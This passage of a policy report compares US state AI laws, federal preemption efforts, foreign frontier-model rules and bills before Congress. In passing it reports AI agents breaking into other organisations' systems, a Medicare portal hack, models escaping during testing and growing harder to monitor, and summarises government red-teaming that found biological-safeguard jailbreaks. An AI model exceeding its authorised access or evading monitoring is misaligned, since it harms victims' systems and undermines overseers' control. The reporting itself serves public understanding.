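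The order also exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but only from the federal legislation that the President's advisers were to draft. The exemptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, and they do not mention frontier safety.

| Step the President ordered | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; no known ruling against a state law |
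| Commerce Department list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently never published |
| Notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Still missing on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter truthful AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not final |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that it has begun |
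| Proposal for a federal statute | None | Published March 20, not enacted |

The Attorney General created the task force in a memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Most of the other steps ran late. In May, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time, and What Comes* (2026) described the Commerce list, the FTC statement and the FCC proceeding as stalled. The Commerce delay also holds up the FCC, whose deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list.

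The FCC proceeding could matter most to the frontier laws, because a national disclosure standard would cover the same subject. But Congress created the FCC to regulate communications, and in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union questioned the agency's authority over AI.

The FTC's theory fits the frontier laws poorly. The agency proposes that if a state makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers, the state is requiring deception, which federal law forbids. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish information about their models, not to change the models' answers. The FTC's main example was also out of date, because Colorado had already repealed the law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

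### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

Colorado's 2024 act would have required AI developers, and businesses using AI for decisions such as hiring, to guard against discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the act would force it to change its Grok model's outputs and make disclosures, and would regulate business far outside Colorado.

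The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later without waiting for the Commerce list. It argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to discriminate by race and sex. This appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

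No court ruled on those arguments. On May 14 Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the act, based mainly on notice to consumers. The administration deserves some of the credit, although Colorado politicians had been trying to amend the act before xAI sued. The department's equal protection claim would not work against the frontier laws, which have nothing to do with race or sex, but xAI's argument about compelled disclosure could be reused against them.

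In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). On November 29, whether the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress acted was still an open question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

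### Broadband money and a memo to Utah

The broadband threat applies to about $21 billion left over from a $42.45 billion programme after states had planned their networks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026), an official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the programme, said the restriction would target "a handful of states" with laws that directly affect AI development. The frontier laws fit that description well. House Democrats said any such restriction would be unlawful because Congress had already set the programme's terms.

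NTIA missed its March deadline and promised guidance for the summer. On September 30, states still did not know how they could use the money for anything other than building networks, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The delay affected every state, so it does not show that any state lost money because of its AI law. California accepted $1.4 billion in November but wrote to the Commerce Department that the grant's vague terms did not override state law. According to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026), the administration gave the letter little weight, so the two sides may still end up in court.

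Informal pressure may have had more effect on frontier safety than the order. In February 2026 the White House sent Utah a one-page memo opposing HB 286, a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia to require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The White House called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. Fiefia later withdrew it, but plans to try again in the coming session. The timing suggests that the memo mattered, although state bills fail for many reasons.

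*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that, six months after the order, other states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills. Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

### Whether the three laws conflict

Supporters of a single national rule point first to the cost of complying with many state laws. States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted at least 145, according to *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion article in Fortune. The article describes a start-up, PerceptIn, that spent more than $344,000 per project on compliance, more than double its research and development costs, and later closed.

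Such costs are a good reason to simplify the rules for businesses that sell or use AI products, but a weak reason to remove the frontier laws, which place most of their duties on the largest developers.

State laws can contradict each other. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, notes in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they would need to do it. The three frontier laws contain no such obvious contradiction, and a developer can satisfy all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as an apparently coordinated set that forms "a coherent compliance regime".

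Duplication could still become expensive. If ten states copied Illinois's audit but each wrote its own standards, a developer might pay for ten audits of the same safety framework. So far the trend is towards similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

A second argument is about who should decide. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict state can in effect set the rules for everyone. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that Sacramento and Albany should not dictate AI policy for the nation. Voters in Ohio have no say over New York's law, and Congress could solve this by passing a national law. Cancelling the state laws without replacing them would leave voters in both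 states without any such rule.

Thierer also warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold America back in its competition with China. That objection would be serious if a state made developers wait for permission to release a model, but none of the three frontier laws does, so they are unlikely to slow developers much.

The best argument for state action is that no federal rule exists to replace these laws. States can also try different rules. After a few years, Congress could compare the states' reporting deadlines and see whether Illinois's audits find problems that self-reporting misses. But the audits have not begun, and the comparison will be harder because incident reports are confidential.

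States are also badly placed to handle some of the dangers, because they have little access to classified intelligence and an epidemic would not stop at a state border. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and subjects such as fraud and deepfakes to the states. This division makes sense once Congress has passed a law on catastrophic risk.

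### After the November elections

The elections make it much less likely that Congress will cancel state AI laws. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Republicans keep control until January 3, but they have failed several times to pass preemption.

Democrats are more likely to support a federal floor, a minimum standard that leaves stricter state laws in force. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting her bipartisan bill along those lines. The White House, by contrast, proposed in March that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

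Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required to end debate in the Senate. If the President vetoed the bill and every member voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override him. The President cannot get a preemption statute without Democratic votes, so a stalemate seems quite possible. It would leave the state laws in force.

The Justice Department and the FTC can continue their campaign whoever controls Congress, but they will face more opposition from the states. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia had already objected to parts of it by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats have now won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. None of the five states has a frontier safety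 law for its attorney general to enforce, but each has consumer protection laws that could apply to AI companies. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general before the winners take office.

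## How do the rules of other countries compare?

The European Union has the most demanding rules on frontier models. It requires developers to test their most capable models, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that do not. South Korea has passed a weaker version of these duties but is not yet imposing fines. China requires companies to go through a security assessment, mainly for prohibited content, before they offer a chatbot to the public. The United Kingdom and Japan rely on cooperation. As of early December 2026, none of these governments requires developers to obtain official confirmation, before releasing a model, that it cannot help with biological weapons.

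### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. That chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes about 1.05 × 10^25 operations, so the model would fall under the EU's strictest duties but well outside the three states' laws.

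A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

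Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from these duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* excuses open-source models from some of the paperwork required of all general-purpose models, but not if they carry systemic risk. The American review framework appears to leave open models out. Like the state laws, the EU chapter has a gap for biological design tools. It does not cover a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous those designs might be, because such a model is not general-purpose.

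### The four main duties

The main duties are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the legal text. A company that provides a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate it with up-to-date, standardised methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies;
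- protect the model and the computers it runs on from cyberattacks.

The first two duties go further than the American state laws, which mainly require a company to follow the framework it wrote. The EU would still require a company to test its model even if its framework left testing out. But the company runs the tests, and no official has to approve the results before release.

Article 55 does not mention biology. The Commission has said that the risks developers must address include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission also listed loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

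### How the code of practice turns the duties into steps

A company can't tell from a phrase such as "assess and mitigate" how much work is enough. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

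Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties are mandatory, so a company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. When the Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused.

For a new model, a signatory goes through roughly these steps:

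1. It writes a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
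4. It compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, explaining the tests, the safeguards and the decision.
6. It monitors the model after release, reports serious incidents and updates its assessment.

The code's definition of biological risk, which is close to the idea of uplift, covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers to making or using a weapon, or significantly increases the harm an attacker could do. A developer can measure uplift with written tests, red-teaming or trials that compare how people perform with and without the model. Testers should have access to versions with few safeguards, so that refusals do not hide the model's capabilities.

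Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model could guide a science graduate through making a known pathogen. California's law would not stop the developer from releasing the model unless the developer's own framework did. If the developer had signed the European code, it could not release the model while the risk exceeded the level it had defined as acceptable. It would first have to reduce the risk by adding safeguards or restricting the release.

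The company still decides what is acceptable. One developer might set its limit at giving a beginner any significant help, and another at replacing a world expert. The AI Office can challenge the weaker limit, which no state official can do in California, but the code gives no numerical threshold for judging whether a limit is too weak.

The code also calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it, so a company that has not signed the code could dispute her reading.

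The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI knew by August 12 that its agent had hacked the Medicare portal. If the portal had belonged to an EU government and the hack had counted as a serious breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by August 17, 24 days before it emailed the Australian government. The AI Office would then have had to warn the victim.

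Most of this material is confidential. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but the public can learn very little from it about whether a model is dangerous.

### The Commission's powers and fines

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

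The Commission usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through outside experts it appoints. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. No American state law gives officials the power to order a dangerous model withdrawn.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

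### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he founded a firm that represents AI providers in the EU and seems to have seen the requests.

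One set of requests went to leading developers and covered how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen said in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

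OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

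Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these rules, which is unsurprising after four months. Nobody yet knows, therefore, how strictly it will judge a company's tests. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. EU law protects people who report breaches of the Act, but it is doubtful how much that would help an employee in San Francisco fired by an American company.

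### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that another article excludes this work from the Act altogether. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

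The argument is strongest for an unreleased model, such as one of those involved in the Hugging Face breach. It is weaker if the company was testing a model it already sold in Europe. The European Commission can also point out that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little purpose if the duties began only at release. The Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

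If the exemption covers every test, the law does not reach the incidents that have worried European officials most, but if it covers none, a company could face the full duties for an experiment that it abandons after a week. A court may eventually have to decide which tests are exempt. Until then, developers have good reason to report, because a fine for staying silent could cost far more than a report.

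### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. The package delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for frontier models.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026.

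It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold and the four main duties. The only amendment to that chapter concerns codes of practice, which the Commission now assesses but does not formally approve through a separate legal act. EU lawmakers noted that codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A company can therefore cite the code to explain how it complies, but signing the code does not prove compliance.

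The omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over AI products that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. These powers are for enforcing the Act's rules on AI products, such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and do not add a biological test for the underlying model.

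### Whether the EU rules bind American developers

American developers must follow the EU rules if they put a model on the EU market, wherever they trained it. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Because developers usually train one model for the whole world, a test the EU requires can reveal a danger before Americans get the model.

This protection has limits. A developer can release a model only in the United States, or release it there first and comply with Europe's rules later. American officials have no right to see the reports OpenAI sends to the AI Office. The Commission can withdraw a model only within the EU, so Americans could keep using it.

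The rules are also weaker for people who modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a published model's tendency to refuse harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so the law has to work mainly by influencing the original developer's decision to publish the weights.

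### The United Kingdom: access without a statute

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, although the government said in July 2024 that it would place requirements on the developers of the most powerful ones. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models. Like CAISI in Washington, AISI tests models by agreement with developers and cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

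The government set up the institute in 2023 and has given it about £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Developers cooperate partly because the institute can find problems they have missed. They often give it models before release, and in some cases versions with weaker safeguards.

In April 2026, the institute published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability also alarmed the White House. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result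 does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

The institute also tests safeguards against biological misuse. In a December 2025 report, it compared two models released six months apart. Its specialists took about ten minutes to find a general method of getting the earlier model to answer biological questions it should have refused, and more than seven hours to find one for the later model.

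In May 2026, the British institute was the only European authority with direct access to Mythos. The EU had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed access in detail, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a different model, also voluntarily. The Commission could not yet enforce its rules. Since August it has been able to demand access, but it still needs people who can run the tests well.

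The British system gives the government a great deal of information but guarantees the public very little. Developers can ignore the institute's findings without breaking British law, and the institute leaves sensitive details out of its public reports.

### China: a check on content before launch

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examines the filing and can test the chatbot by asking it questions. Companies normally wait for the filing to go through before they launch.

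Technical requirements from 2024, which a national standard largely carried over in 2025, show what a company has to test. They list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets;
- violations of other people's rights, including privacy;
- answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

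The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions that the chatbot should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Neither the EU nor any American state sets pass marks in law.

But the marks measure whether a chatbot gives prohibited answers, not what the model can do. Since the list covers terrorism and violence, a tester might include a question about making a weapon. If the chatbot refused, it would pass, even if a user could get the answer by rewording the question. The list of 31 risks does not require a company to measure whether its model would make it easier for a beginner to develop a biological weapon.

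China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee updated in September 2025, warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that include red-teaming.

China's Interim Measures exempt research and internal use that does not reach the public there. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without a filing. The rules also apply to services inside China, so they do little to protect someone in the United States who downloads a Chinese model's weights. Companies' filings go to the state, and the regulator publishes lists of approved services, but the public does not get the test results.

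### South Korea: a similar duty with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It combines support for the industry with rules on transparency and on uses that can seriously affect people, such as medical care and lending. One article covers the most powerful systems, which the government's decree defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations. California uses the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's.

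A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law applies to foreign companies whose AI affects users in South Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The duty to manage risks resembles the EU's, but the article does not mention biological weapons or require any particular test for them, so a company could decide that a general risk assessment covers them.

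The penalties are very different. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that neglects the duty on powerful systems would generally be fined only after ignoring a ministry order to comply. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so none is likely before late January 2027. For a large American developer, the ministry's order and the bad publicity would matter much more than the fine.

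The grace period makes sense for start-ups that have to learn a new law, but less sense for the few companies that can train a model above 10^26 operations, because they already do much of this work for the EU and California.

### Japan: promotion without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. Its main purpose is to increase AI research and use, which the government considers too low compared with other rich countries. The act created a headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, but the act sets no penalty if they do not.

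Japan's government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved. Firms in Japan usually take official advice seriously, so this power could have more effect than the law's text suggests. It still depends on a company's willingness to cooperate, and a foreign developer with little business in Japan has less reason to care about its standing with the ministries.

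Japan relies on guidelines for safety testing. Its AI safety institute publishes advice on evaluation and red-teaming. Japan also led the Group of Seven's Hiroshima process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers who follow the code are expected to consider whether a model could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to publish reports on their models' capabilities and limits. OpenAI's voluntary report to the OECD came out of this process.

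### A strict Europe and a lawless America

The EU places a general duty on developers of frontier models to test them and reduce their dangers, backed by large fines. US federal law has no equivalent.

It is wrong about several others. The EU does not license models or set a safety test that they have to pass. Much of its system depends on what developers report about themselves, as the organisers of an open letter to European leaders complained in November. Uuk says they want the EU to become able to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results.

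American states are also stricter than the EU in some ways. California makes large developers publish their full safety frameworks, apart from redactions, while the EU receives most of this information in confidence. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit every year. The EU's code calls for outside evaluation of models, but neither the code nor the Act requires an annual audit of the whole company.

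The US federal government has also acted more drastically than the EU. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, without an AI statute or a published standard. It has also made DNA screening a condition of research funding, while the EU's binding screening rules are still a proposal. An American developer is therefore subject to considerable government power, but knows less in advance about what the government expects than a European one does.

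The table compares the rules for developers as of early December 2026. A duty is "binding" if a company breaks the law by ignoring it, however small the penalty. Of the state laws, only California's is in force.

| | US federal | US states | EU | UK | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary: CAISI agreements and the June 2026 order | Binding: but only to follow the company's own framework | Binding: evaluation and adversarial testing | Voluntary: AI Security Institute | None: binding tests cover prohibited content | Binding: risk assessment above 10^26 operations | Voluntary: guidelines |
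| Biological misuse | Voluntary: the Accord and company safeguards | Binding: but only to follow the company's own framework | Binding: a general duty, with details in a voluntary code | Voluntary: tests of safeguards | Voluntary: government guidance | None: no specific rule | Voluntary: Hiroshima code of conduct |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Voluntary: system cards and company policies | Binding: published frameworks and reports to the state | Binding: mostly confidential reports to the AI Office | Voluntary: company policies | Binding: filings with the regulator | Binding: results go to the ministry | Voluntary: Hiroshima reports |

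## What would the bills before Congress change?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any bill requiring developers to test frontier models, restrict biological misuse or report safety incidents. The most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would turn the states' rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports into federal law. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. The American AI Security Act would go further on testing by having the National Security Agency (NSA) examine models before release.

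Any bill still pending on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Several other proposals are drafts or outlines that no member of Congress has introduced.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

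The sponsors then divided the package into separate bills. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but the bill does not appear to have left committee. It had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November 18 (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

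### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the three state laws. The bill groups companies by size, and each group has all the duties of the smaller groups plus additional ones.

| Developer | Revenue over the past three years | AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
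|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

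The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover some companies that are exempt from the states' main duties. Suppose a start-up trains a frontier model, spends $2 billion on AI over three years and earns $100 million. It would need a framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which require one only from companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

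The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models. The bill would also leave out most biological design tools, as the state laws do.

### Who would test the models

Developers would still run their own tests. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they set danger thresholds, check each model against them, and use the results to decide on release and internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

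The bill covers biological weapons through its definition of catastrophic risk, which uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as the state laws. It could cover less sophisticated help with a weapon, because it requires only that the help be "not publicly available", while the states' definition requires "expert-level" help. The bill does not prescribe a biological test, but the Under Secretary could include one in the minimum requirements, and a later Under Secretary could remove it.

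The annual auditor would check whether a large developer follows its own framework, much like the auditors Illinois will require from 2028. The licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

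A verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended fixes. The verifier would then have seven days to assess that response. The developer would also publish a redacted copy of the report.

A developer could reject a recommended fix without breaking the law, but it would have to explain why, and the verifier's unfavourable opinion would go to the Commerce Department. If the verifier concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

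Under the bill, developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which could tempt a verifier to be lenient. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved models with inadequate safeguards. But victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

### What developers would disclose

Any frontier developer would have to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report would include the results of the risk assessments made under the developer's framework. Publishing a model's weights would count as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. The developer could redact trade secrets and information that threatens public safety, but the Under Secretary would get a full copy.

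The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws require death or bodily injury in both cases. OpenAI would therefore have had a much clearer duty to report the Hugging Face breach, although the bill does not define "loss of control" and would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face.

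The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report 30 days late could owe $30 million. The text does not protect whistleblowers. Congress would have to add that protection through a measure such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### How the Secretary could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is "present or impending". It would not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model.

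1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show adequate evidence. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, that lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding.
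4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

No court could review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of business before a judge looked at the evidence. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for ten years. An order would do little about weights that a developer had already published, because it would generally not bind others who had downloaded copies.

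This procedure would be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June through a private letter. Under the bill, it would have had to give reasons and a hearing. But officials could argue that export controls rest on a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign armies, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

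In a commentary on the June draft, the Institute for Law & AI argued for a statutory procedure on the grounds that the government's existing powers were not designed for frontier models and gave the affected company no due process. A defined power would also let officials stop a release when the danger is biological, which they cannot do now because the June executive order only provides for voluntary reviews.

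### A ceiling on state law, and Trahan's floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act is a ceiling in three areas. States could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks on those risks;
- reports of safety incidents to the government.

These areas cover most of what the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require. States could still enforce general laws, protect children from AI harms and set terms for their own purchases. The June draft would limit state laws for three years, but this limit has no end date.

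The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether obligations that states had already created are covered, although the ban on enforcing such laws suggests that the sponsors meant to include them. A state law that required developers to run their own biological tests, but not to publish the results or hire an outsider, also does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. Developers would probably argue that such a law interferes with the federal scheme, and courts would have to decide.

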